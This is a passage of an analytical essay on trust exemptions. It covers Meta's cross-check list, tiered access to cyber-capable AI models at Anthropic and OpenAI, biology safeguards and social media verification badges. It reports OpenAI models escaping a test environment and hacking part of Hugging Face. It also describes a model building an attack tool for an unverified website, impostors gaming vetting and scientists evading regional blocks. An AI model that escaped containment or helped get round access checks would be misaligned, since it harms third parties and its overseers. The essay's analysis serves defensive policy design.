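In December 2022 Clegg also announced a process for removing accounts from the list, so that it would not grow "without the proper controls in place." Meta renamed the list-based review Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. In March 2025, according to Meta's report on the first half of that year, the cross-check teams asked the Board how they could expand coverage to more users.

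By August 2025, more than 799,000 US accounts, groups and pages were getting the extra review, up from 13,500 in November 2020, according to *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the growth may come from changes in what Meta counts, because it merged and reorganised its lists in 2022. A longer list may also be fairer, if it includes more of the journalists and activists whom Meta used to overlook. But Meta guarantees review to every listed account, so it needs more reviewers to avoid another backlog.

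These numbers became public because New Mexico sued Meta for deceiving Facebook's users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a deposition, which the state played in court in September 2026, that he had not seen the list and was not sure whether Meta had adopted the Board's recommendations. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that he strenuously disputed that the list contradicted the company's promises of equal enforcement. The jury found against Meta, and in October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion. Rijo writes that the longest passage of the written judgment is about cross-check. The penalty also covered other conduct. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, traces the case to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook data, and *'No corporation is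 too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) adds misleading statements about hate speech and misinformation. Meta expects to win on appeal.

Ordinary users still suffer from the errors that cross-check was meant to prevent. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake in July 2026, and that users could often appeal only to another automated system.

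### Four designs compared

An operator could let trusted accounts skip enforcement altogether, leave their flagged posts visible until someone reviews them, hide the posts until then, or exempt the accounts only from certain categories of rule. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a platform flags 1,000 posts from listed accounts, of which 600 are legitimate and 400 break the rules. Of these flags, 500 are for spam, and only 50 of those are correct. Each post would get 100,000 views if left alone, 90% of them in the first five days. Review takes five days and makes no mistakes.

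| Design | Views of rule-breaking posts | Views that legitimate posts lose |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption: remove at once | 0 | 60 million |
| Full skip | 40 million | 0 |
| Delay, post visible | 36 million | 0 |
| Delay, post hidden | 0 | 54 million |
| Exemption from spam rules only | 5 million | 15 million |

At this review speed, leaving posts visible until they are reviewed is almost the same as not enforcing the rules, while hiding them almost amounts to removal. Faster review improves both designs. If posts get half their views on the first day and review takes one day, harmful posts get 20 million views when posts stay visible, and legitimate posts lose 30 million views when posts are hidden.

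A delay affects both designs in proportion, so it doesn't change which is better. This example has 1.5 legitimate posts for every harmful one, so leaving posts visible is better only if a view of a harmful post does less than 1.5 times as much damage as the loss of a view of a legitimate one. Meta reported overturn rates of 30% to 90% for listed accounts, which would put this break-even figure between about 0.4 and 9. Leaving posts visible may be better for spam, because a view does so little damage, but hiding is right for intimate images posted without consent, even when nine flags in ten are mistaken.

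The Oversight Board recommended something similar. It wanted Meta to remove or hide severe content during review, with a notice in its place, and to consider milder measures for less severe content, such as showing the post to fewer people. Meta accepted the recommendation in full and added that it already removed some extremely severe content while review was pending. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Board's report, based on Meta's own answers, that flagged posts stayed fully accessible.

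Hiding posts during review harms legitimate ones, since a report from a polling station is of little use five days after the election. If posts stay visible, slow review harms viewers and victims, who may not know that a review is under way. Hiding the posts shifts that harm to the owners of prominent accounts, who have contacts inside the company and will presumably demand a quick decision.

The visible design has no real equivalent for an AI developer, because a developer can't take back an answer that a user has already read. The developer can either use the hidden design, holding the answer until a reviewer approves it, or lift the checks only for some subjects.

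### Narrow exemptions and what attackers want

All the figures in the table assume that the accounts are controlled by their rightful owners. If a thief takes over a listed account, nearly everything he posts will be harmful. A visible delay guarantees him an audience for as long as the review takes, and a full skip lets him continue until someone notices the theft. If the platform hides flagged posts until they are reviewed, he gains nothing from the exemption unless a reviewer wrongly clears one.

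The spam exemption does best in the table, with a combined 20 million harmful and lost views, but it may be a bad choice against this thief. Someone who steals a newspaper's account to advertise a fake investment needs the same exemption that the newspaper has. Meta told the Oversight Board that it used technical corrections mainly for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation. Its example of a good use was exempting reputable publishers whose frequent posting its classifier mistakes for spam. A narrower exemption that ignored how often the publisher posts would help it almost as much, and the account's links would still be checked for fraud.

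The same approach could work where a mistake would be far more dangerous. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order screens every order for sequences from dangerous organisms, and a vaccine laboratory works on one of these organisms, a virus. If the company exempts the laboratory from screening, anyone who steals the laboratory's credential can order material from any of the organisms. If the exemption covers only the virus that the laboratory has approval to study, screening still blocks the thief's orders for the others. The narrower exemption causes some over-blocking, because the laboratory needs a new approval each time its research moves to another organism.

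## Setting tiers of access to dual-use AI models

AI developers at first planned to grant exemptions one customer at a time. In 2025, for example, Anthropic planned to lift its weapons classifiers for customers its staff had vetted. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programs with published tiers, open to applications from individuals as well as companies. Cybersecurity drove this change much more than biology did.

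### From chosen partners to open applications

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users fewer refusals on security work. Anthropic started two programs that spring. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure the most critical software use Claude Mythos, which was not available to the public (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's more widely available Opus and Sonnet models for professionals who applied. OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos, but the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) noted that within two weeks of the verification program's launch, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders.

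In August OpenAI split its program, by then part of a set of security products called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security testing. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most companies to start with Blue. Anthropic had said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos to many more organisations. In October it split the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and included Mythos in all of them.

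Anthropic needed a larger program partly because, by its own account, the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". When it released Opus 5.5 in September, it temporarily widened the safety margin again while it worked on false positives, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Until the classifiers improve, verification is therefore the main way for many security professionals to avoid over-blocking.

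The early exemptions produced results. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. It also cites Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Either the fixes came in time or most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, and Garrity's count alone can't show which. Anthropic said in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever.

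### Anthropic's three tiers

The table shows the rules Anthropic has applied since October 2026. Several of them mention bug bounties, which are rewards a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its software.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
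| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals, including bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | Proof of a record in security testing, which varies with the type of applicant | Authority to test such systems, and details of the work that Red Team Access does not allow |
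| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |
| Wait before reapplying | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Always prohibited | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | Same | Same |

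An established testing firm needs only one of these to qualify for Red Team Access: an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

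Most of this evidence shows that an applicant exists and knows how to attack computers, which a capable criminal could also show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Someone with that history could truthfully call himself a bug bounty hunter. The requirements for smaller firms are harder to fake, because a year-old registration can't be obtained quickly and Anthropic can check the names of certified testers.

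The short wait before reapplying helps honest applicants who used the wrong account or left out a certificate, but it also gives impostors many attempts. With a two-day review and a seven-day wait, a rejected applicant for Defense Access could try about 40 times a year. At the 2% pass rate in the earlier example, an impostor who did so would have a 55% chance of getting in, unless Anthropic recognised him from a previous attempt.

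Approval covers only independent bug bounty research and security work on an organisation's own products and systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval, and those clients may not write prompts to the model or see its raw output. Without this rule, an exempt firm could build a chatbot on its account and pass the exemption on to customers Anthropic had not vetted.

### One exploit at OpenAI's three levels

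OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates the company's access levels at the time with two linked requests about a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The first is for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. An ordinary user of GPT‑5.5 gets a warning or a refusal, perhaps with an offer of something safer, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

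The second request is to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even the Trusted Access user and offers to help check systems that the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to customers who passed stronger verification, builds a tool that attacks the site and collects the output from any machine it breaks into. In the published example, the model had run the tool only against a local test server.

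The user doesn't mention permission in either request. They name a website without offering any evidence that they own it or have a contract to test it, and GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool anyway. OpenAI relies on what it knows about the account to tell a hired tester from a criminal, but it can't tell from the account whether this website belongs to a client. The penetration tester who wants revenge on her former employer would get the same tool. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised.

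OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, is better at staying within the limits a tester sets. In the summer of 2026, the company's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI included a simulation of this incident in the new model's training. That protects an honest tester from a model that attacks more than she asked it to, but it doesn't stop a criminal from setting limits that include his victim's systems.

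The upper level of access now gives users a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. In May, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. According to Johnson, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-6 Cyber's abilities with exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which the software's owners have since patched. Fraudulent access to this model is more useful to an attacker than access to the May version, so the effort of forging an application is less of a deterrent. OpenAI has added identity checks and monitoring, and at first it is offering the model to only some Daybreak Red customers.

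The two companies also draw the line between defence and attack in different places. According to SiliconANGLE, Daybreak Blue does not help users determine whether a newly discovered vulnerability is exploitable, so they need Daybreak Red for that. Anthropic lists vulnerability validation under Defense Access, its lowest tier. An attacker can compare such descriptions and apply to whichever company asks for the least evidence for the help he wants.

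### What the safeguards stop in each tier

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 at different levels of access on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks. The Hacker News reports that the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for a user outside the verification program. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards, so the other 16 were apparently beyond its ability.

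Anthropic said these evaluations gave it confidence that it could safely widen access. The Defense Access result supports that, since the safeguards would still have blocked an impostor in this tier on 92% of the tasks. An impostor in the higher Red Team tier would have got as much help as from a model without safeguards. On this test, that tier is protected only by vetting, which should keep impostors out, and monitoring, which might catch them later.

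OpenAI's results look similar. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Security testers can hardly do their jobs if a classifier keeps blocking their simulated attacks, so any tier that suits them will have weak checks on simulated attacks.

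The CyScenarioBench figures suggest how strict the vetting needs to be. Suppose a determined attacker gets past the ordinary safeguards 1% of the time by rewording his requests, and the safeguards in each tier stop him as often as they did in the test. He would get past them 8% of the time with Defense Access and every time with Red Team Access. By the earlier break-even calculation, applying for Defense Access is worthwhile for him only if more than 12.5% of impostors pass the vetting, and applying for Red Team Access only if more than 1% do. Anthropic would need about 300 rejected test applications in a row to confirm that fewer than 1% of impostors pass, compared with 47 for the 6.25% in the earlier example.

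These estimates are rough. With no blocks in 50 tasks, the true block rate in the Red Team tier could still be as high as 6%. The classifiers may also be better at stopping work that remains prohibited, such as extortion, than at stopping tasks like those in the benchmark. But the gap between the two tiers is large enough to justify asking for much stronger evidence in the upper one.

Anthropic's access tiers differ mostly in their safeguards, since verified and ordinary customers can both use Opus 5.5. According to its system card, Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every reported cyber evaluation. Anyone who finds a reliable way around the public safeguards would therefore have little reason to apply for verification.

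### Who the tiers leave out

Independent and early-career researchers have the most reason to object to these rules. A self-employed penetration tester does the same work as one at a large firm, but she can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual. Defense Access is open to her, but the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in that tier. If she founded a company, it might qualify with a recent CVE credit in its own name. Otherwise she would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester. Students like those Campbell and colleagues studied usually have no professional record, but they need to practise attacks to learn to defend against them.

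Individuals can join the lower tiers easily. Anthropic requires a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may ask for a live selfie. AppSec Santa's author, who applied under the earlier version of the program, was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. OpenAI also approves individuals for Daybreak. Favouring organisations in the upper tier is practical because Anthropic can vet 75 testers at one firm through a single application, rather than 75 applications from freelancers.

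Developers can also help defenders without giving them access to a less restricted model. Anthropic's OSS Scanner offers open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models, and the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to request subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee funding or a place. Free scans are the safest of these measures because they give an attacker no credential to steal. They help people who maintain software, but they can't replace direct access to a model for researchers who look for new kinds of attack.

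Another objection is that the companies have too much discretion. Anthropic may still reject an applicant who meets its published criteria, and it can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Both companies also sell security products, so a security firm may need a competitor's permission to use the best tools.

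This makes some users uneasy, as a dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed. Johnson reports that OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some users were angry because they feared that OpenAI would use their work to train a rival to their businesses. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training and that it had meant to use the data only for safety. Members who earn their living with these models could do little except complain or leave.

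Operators need some discretion. If an attacker steals a credential, the operator needs to suspend it at once, because a hearing beforehand would give the attacker time to use it. This is a good reason for fast suspension, but a weaker reason to leave rejected applicants with no option except to reapply a week later. A company could suspend access first, then explain its decision and let the user contest it.

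An exemption can also cover more people than its description suggests. Anthropic describes Defense Access as a tier for security teams and other employees who regularly do security work. On its Team plan, however, approval exempts every user in the organisation. If a company with three security engineers and forty salespeople qualifies, someone who steals any of the 43 accounts faces lighter checks. Enterprise customers can avoid this by assigning access to particular roles.

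### Biologists with an unclear purpose

None of Anthropic's cyber tiers relaxes its biology safeguards. Opus 5.5 came out with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5. The September 2026 threat report concludes that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through trusted user programs, and says that other developers have taken similar steps. Its evidence is five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The scientists had evaded the blocks that keep users in some countries from reaching Anthropic's models. The report does not say that they intended harm or that any of them held an exemption.

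In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes in the chikungunya virus, including changes in how well it spreads and evades immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. It banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days and later sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, a researcher with what the report calls "a credible institutional context" spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on stronger models limited him to Anthropic's weakest ones, which mostly gave him clerical help.

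The classifiers intervened much less in the other three cases. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox, for a laboratory with access to high-containment facilities. The classifiers allowed this because the proposed experiment would weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Another researcher used Claude to design new molecules based on animal venoms. The researcher wanted to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the starting material acts on the same targets as paralytic toxins. The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let most of the venom and toxin work proceed.

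These cases are good evidence that a classifier can't judge the purpose of expert research, but weaker evidence that vetting can. A virologist with a university post and publications would pass most checks of professional standing. A biosafety certificate, which Wybitul would require for the riskiest biology, might not help either, because it shows that a laboratory can handle a pathogen safely, and a weapons program would need the same skill.

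A scientist may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the truth only after promotion into an inner circle. Before then, they could have passed an interview about their intentions by answering honestly.

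Refusing everyone at a suspect institution would block legitimate research. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Vetting therefore has to cover the project as well as the person, including who funds the work and where it will take place. In the chikungunya case, the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which a check of their qualifications alone would have missed.

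## Deciding what a verification badge must prove

AI developers publish the conditions for their access tiers, but a social network's verification badge doesn't show what the platform checked, so people who see it have to guess. Suppose an account called Dr Jane Moss gives advice about diabetes. Its badge might mean that a real person runs the account, that this person is Jane Moss, that Jane Moss is well known, that she is a qualified doctor, or that her advice is trustworthy.

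These claims need different evidence. A live selfie can show that a real person is behind the account, but showing her name takes something like a passport. Neither proves that she has a medical licence, and a licence wouldn't stop her from promoting a useless supplement. An operator that exempts badged accounts from some of its checks can make the same mistake as a reader and rely on a claim that nobody verified.

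### Twitter's badge before and after November 2022

Twitter, now called X, introduced badges in 2009 because removing impostors after they appeared wasn't enough. For 13 years it reserved the blue badge for active, notable accounts whose owners had proved their identity, for example with a driving licence. The badge therefore supported two of the five claims, name and notability. Critics objected when racists and other extremists received badges, and Twitter acknowledged in 2017 that the public also took the badge as an endorsement.

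Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on 9 November the company began selling the same blue badge for $8 a month without asking for proof of identity. Impostors appeared so quickly that Twitter suspended sales two days later. In the best-known case, described in *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), someone bought a badge for an account named after the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Patients and healthcare providers responded with hope and confusion. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, and by then Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars. Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much of the fall the post caused.

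Twitter resumed sales in December. Buyers now needed a confirmed phone number and an account that was not brand new. Twitter also added gold badges for businesses and grey ones for governments. The blue badge remained easy to abuse. A Washington Post journalist got one in the name of US senator Ed Markey by renaming an existing account and buying a temporary phone number.

Until April 2023, accounts verified under the old rules kept their badges, which looked the same in the feed as the paid ones. To tell them apart, a reader had to open the account's profile and click on the badge. Xiao and colleagues checked 2.85 million accounts in January 2023 and found about 23,300 that had newly bought a blue badge and about 19,800 that still had only the old one. So more than half of the blue badges in this sample, which favoured frequent posters in English, came without an identity check.

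On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One of the accounts that shared it had a blue badge and a name that suggested a connection to the news agency Bloomberg. US share prices dipped briefly, and local fire officials said there had been no explosion. Under the new rules, the badge didn't show who had posted the photograph. A badge under the old rules would have shown that, but it would still have been no evidence that the photograph was real.

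### What the subscription changed

Paying for a badge also affected where posts appeared. According to Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta... but I'm not John Travolta*, Twitter began giving priority to posts from verified accounts in January 2023, saying this would help people see "content that is relevant, credible, and safe." Twitter was thus ranking posts as if a payment and a phone number were evidence of credibility.

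The documented boost is narrower than many people assumed. Brewster, Howard and Schimmel (2023) initially reported in *'Verified' Users on X Account for 73 Percent of the Most Viral*, an analysis for the news-rating company NewsGuard, that the boost applied to users' feeds. They corrected the article after X told them that it applied to replies and search results but not to home feeds. X had not disclosed the size of the boost. Brewster and colleagues thought it was significant and perhaps crucial, but they inferred this from how many viral posts came from subscribers, who may also post more or have more followers.

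It is less clear whether X's spam filters were also less strict with subscribers. X's rules barred badged accounts from spamming, and Musk promised to suspend any that did, but neither Brewster and colleagues nor the two academic teams tested how X enforced this. A ranking boost means that more people see whatever a classifier misses, though it isn't an exemption from the classifier. In *Renting credibility*, an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) consider the algorithm's treatment of the badge more dangerous than confusion over what the badge means.

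A badge that anyone can buy may be a sign of higher risk. Xiao and colleagues read recent posts from 157 accounts with paid badges, 173 with old badges and 149 chosen at random. Promoters of particular cryptocurrencies or digital collectibles were significantly more common among the paid accounts than in either other group. Promoting a cryptocurrency isn't necessarily fraud. But suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a scammer, and that 10% of scammers buy a badge while 1% of honest users do. About one badge holder in 100 would then be a scammer, so an operator that raised its threshold for badge holders would be relaxing its checks on a group ten times as risky as users overall.

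### What readers infer

Xiao and colleagues also surveyed 299 US adults in January 2023. Twitter had stopped checking identity for the blue badge, but 52% believed that it still did. 57% knew that the badge required payment, so at least 25 people must have believed both. Twitter also used different badge colours for different kinds of account, but 80% did not know what a gold badge meant and 87% did not know what a grey one meant. Most participants failed an attention check, but the researchers blamed its confusing wording, because the written answers showed that people had been paying attention.

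Misunderstanding a badge doesn't necessarily make people believe the posts beside it. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) showed each participant one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about coffee. Some tweets had a blue badge, some had the words "Verified account," and some had neither. The researchers asked whether the participant would act on the information, for example by eating at the restaurant. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,041 people, 53.1% of those who saw the badge said they were more likely to act, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no mark. The difference was not statistically significant, and an earlier experiment with 748 people had found no effect either.

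A badge could still have a modest effect, since the margin of error in the larger experiment allows for an increase from 51% to roughly 58%. More importantly, Vaidya and colleagues deliberately used unknown accounts and topics that nobody felt strongly about, so their experiments couldn't measure what a badge does for an account impersonating a well-known company. The fake Eli Lilly account did its damage because people knew the company's name and believed that the company was speaking.

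Powers and colleagues tested something closer to impersonation. They showed 1,600 US adults two contradictory posts, only one of which had a badge. In one version, two accounts claimed to be the same police department and disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat. In the other, two doctors disagreed about whether coffee was linked to a disease. Across both versions, 44% of participants thought the badged post was more likely to be correct, 24% chose the other, and the rest thought either could be right. The preference for the badged post was stronger in the police version. That makes sense if the badge confirms identity, because one of the police accounts is presumably fake, whereas both doctors could be who they say they are and still disagree.

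Participants then read a description of what the platform checked before awarding a badge. When the platform required government ID, 78% favoured the badged post, compared with 72% when it required only a phone number or email address. When only notable accounts could have a badge, 81% favoured the badged post, compared with 69% when anyone could have one. So notability influenced readers at least as much as proof of identity, although an account's fame is not evidence that its post about coffee is correct. Whether the badge cost money made no significant difference. People scrolling through a feed probably think less about badges than these participants, who had just read a policy and were comparing two posts side by side.

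### Verified accounts and false claims about a war

The most quoted figure about paid badges comes from a NewsGuard study of ten false or unsubstantiated claims about the war between Israel and Hamas. For each claim, Brewster and colleagues found the 25 posts promoting it that drew the most engagement between 7 and 14 October 2023. Accounts with badges wrote 186 of the 250 posts, or 74%. Posts advancing the ten claims were viewed more than 100 million times that week. One badged account that shared five of the claims had bought its badge a month earlier, after Twitter banned it in 2022 and later reinstated it. Reporters once needed identity documents to get the same badge.

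The 74% figure doesn't show that badges made false claims spread, because Brewster and colleagues did not count how many of the most popular accurate posts about the war came from badged accounts. If that share was also 74%, their result would show only that subscribers wrote most of the popular posts on X. They also selected posts by engagement, so their sample leaves out the many false posts that few people saw. Subscribers may have written more than 74% of the false posts in the sample, because X had let them hide their badges since August, as AFP's *X lets users hide once-vaunted Twitter blue check; Musk offers legal aid* (2023) reported.

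ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found 2,000 misleading posts by verified accounts in the first month of the war, with half a billion views in total. They searched only for posts by verified accounts, so their count can't settle the comparison either. Both investigations do show that a paid badge is poor evidence of accuracy, which is enough to rule out an exemption based on it.

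### The European Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found X's paid badge deceived users and left them more exposed to scams, including impersonation fraud. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data.

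The decision doesn't oblige other platforms to check anyone's identity. Poland's communications regulator, UKE, explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the act contains no such duty. X's offence was to present accounts as verified without confirming who owned them.

Verdict reports that, during the investigation, X published a notice saying the badge went to "active, secure, and non-deceptive" subscribers whether or not they were notable, but a notice can help only the people who read it. Powers and colleagues found that in 2023, after months of news coverage about the change, about a quarter of the participants they asked about Twitter still described its badge as proof of identity.

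X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. X complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation" and "a tortured interpretation" of its obligations, in a statement quoted by Briefly's *Digital Services Act*. In March it proposed changes to the badge, but the Commission gave no details of them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that in July the EU accepted X's plan to fix violations of its digital content rules. The court must still decide whether the original badge broke the law, whatever X changes.

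The US government applied in September to support X in court. Its arguments, set out in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), concern the Commission's power over American companies and the Commission's decision to hold Musk himself liable, not whether the badge misled anyone. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and was ready to defend it (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

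### Other designs in 2026

Since late July 2026, Facebook has offered a free badge to users who record a short video selfie. Meta compares the selfie with the photos already on the profile, according to The News International's *Why is Meta giving millions of Facebook users a free verification badge?* (2026). Agarwal (2026), in *Facebook is getting a free verified badge to help spot real people*, presents the badge as a way to know that a real person is behind a profile before dating, chatting with or buying from them. The comparison should stop a fraudster who uses a stranger's photos, but it can't stop one who uses his own face and a false name.

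In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) welcome the badge being free but argue that it falls short of what users should get. Writing for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, they want the regulator Ofcom to set a standard for how robust verification must be. The standard matters because UK law requires large platforms to let adults filter out unverified users, and any badge that gets an account past this filter works as a source exemption.

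Other platforms check names. Meta's paid badges, which it opened to everyone in 2023, require government ID as well as a subscription. LinkedIn lets users prove their identity through an outside company or confirm where they work through their employer's email system. For someone contacted by a supposed recruiter, proof of the sender's employment can be more useful than proof of their identity.

Bluesky, a smaller network, has let selected organisations act as verifiers since April 2025. The New York Times, for example, can verify its own journalists, and readers can click the badge to see who vouched for the account. mu's *Trusted Verifier Program* describes a broader version on another network, where universities, businesses, political parties and professional groups can verify their members for free. mu rejects notability as a subjective and inconsistent standard, and criticises Bluesky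 for taking an approach similar to Twitter's original one.

A newspaper knows who works for it, which the platform could learn only by asking. But verifiers differ in what they can confirm. A medical association may be able to confirm that a member is a doctor, while a political party can confirm little more than membership. If an operator exempts anyone with a badge, regardless of who issued it, party members will get the same treatment as doctors.

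### The case for cheap, open verification

Musk's criticism of the old Twitter badge as a "lords & peasants system" had some merit, because impersonation can also harm a local plumber or a woman on a dating site, and neither could have qualified as notable. When Powers and colleagues asked survey participants for one change to a policy that limited badges to notable people, 19% wanted to open it to everyone. Only 8% of those who saw an open policy wanted to restrict it to notable accounts.

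A fee can also deter bots. Musk argued that AI had made it trivial to create 100,000 humanlike accounts. At $8 a month each, badges for all of them would cost $800,000 a month, and a bot operator can't share one subscription among several accounts as he can a phone number. But $8 is little to an impostor who needs only one account and hopes to make thousands from a scam. Xiao and colleagues also point out that the accounts most at risk from impersonation are not the ones that choose to pay.

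Opening verification to everyone was therefore a reasonable idea. Twitter's mistake was to drop the identity check but keep a badge that people associated with one. Meta opened its paid badges to everyone three months later and kept the check. Xiao and colleagues recommend separate marks for subscribers and for people whose identity the platform has confirmed, which would let a platform sell subscriptions without misleading users. A selfie badge is also valuable as long as it doesn't mislead people about what the platform checked. It may suit an activist who can show that she is a real person but can't safely reveal her name.

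### Matching the exemption to the claim

An exemption should relax only the checks that the verified claim makes less necessary. If Eli Lilly proves its identity, a platform can stop flagging its account as a possible impostor, but proof of identity doesn't show that the company's posts are accurate. The platform also needs to know that the owner still controls the account, because attackers can take over accounts, as they did with prominent Twitter accounts in 2020.

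The table lists a suggested exemption for each claim. The most valuable exemptions depend on qualifications or past conduct, and none of the blue badges described here established either.

| Claim | Check that supports it | Exemption it could justify | Checks to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person | Live selfie, with a limit on accounts per person | Fewer tests for bots | Fraud and impersonation |
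| This named person or organisation | Government ID that matches the account name, or proof that an organisation controls its official website | No automatic removal for impersonation | Everything the account posts |
| A notable person | Proof of identity, plus public office or independent press coverage | Faster human review of flagged posts, because a mistake affects more people | All content rules, with severe material hidden during review |
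| A qualified person | Proof of identity, plus a current entry in a professional register | Lighter checks on subjects the qualification covers | All other subjects, and the most dangerous requests |
| A trustworthy person | A long record of good conduct that the operator keeps reviewing | A higher threshold for the kinds of violation the record covers | Severe harms and sudden changes in behaviour |

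## Choosing and removing the bodies that issue credentials

An operator usually has to rely on another body, such as a medical register or an employer, to confirm that an applicant is a doctor or a reporter. It must choose which of these issuers to trust and decide what to do when one turns out to be careless. Browser makers have dealt with both problems for decades. They rely on certificate authorities to confirm which website a user has reached, and they have removed several, including one that had recently supplied more than 30% of the web's valid certificates.

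### How a browser decides to trust a website

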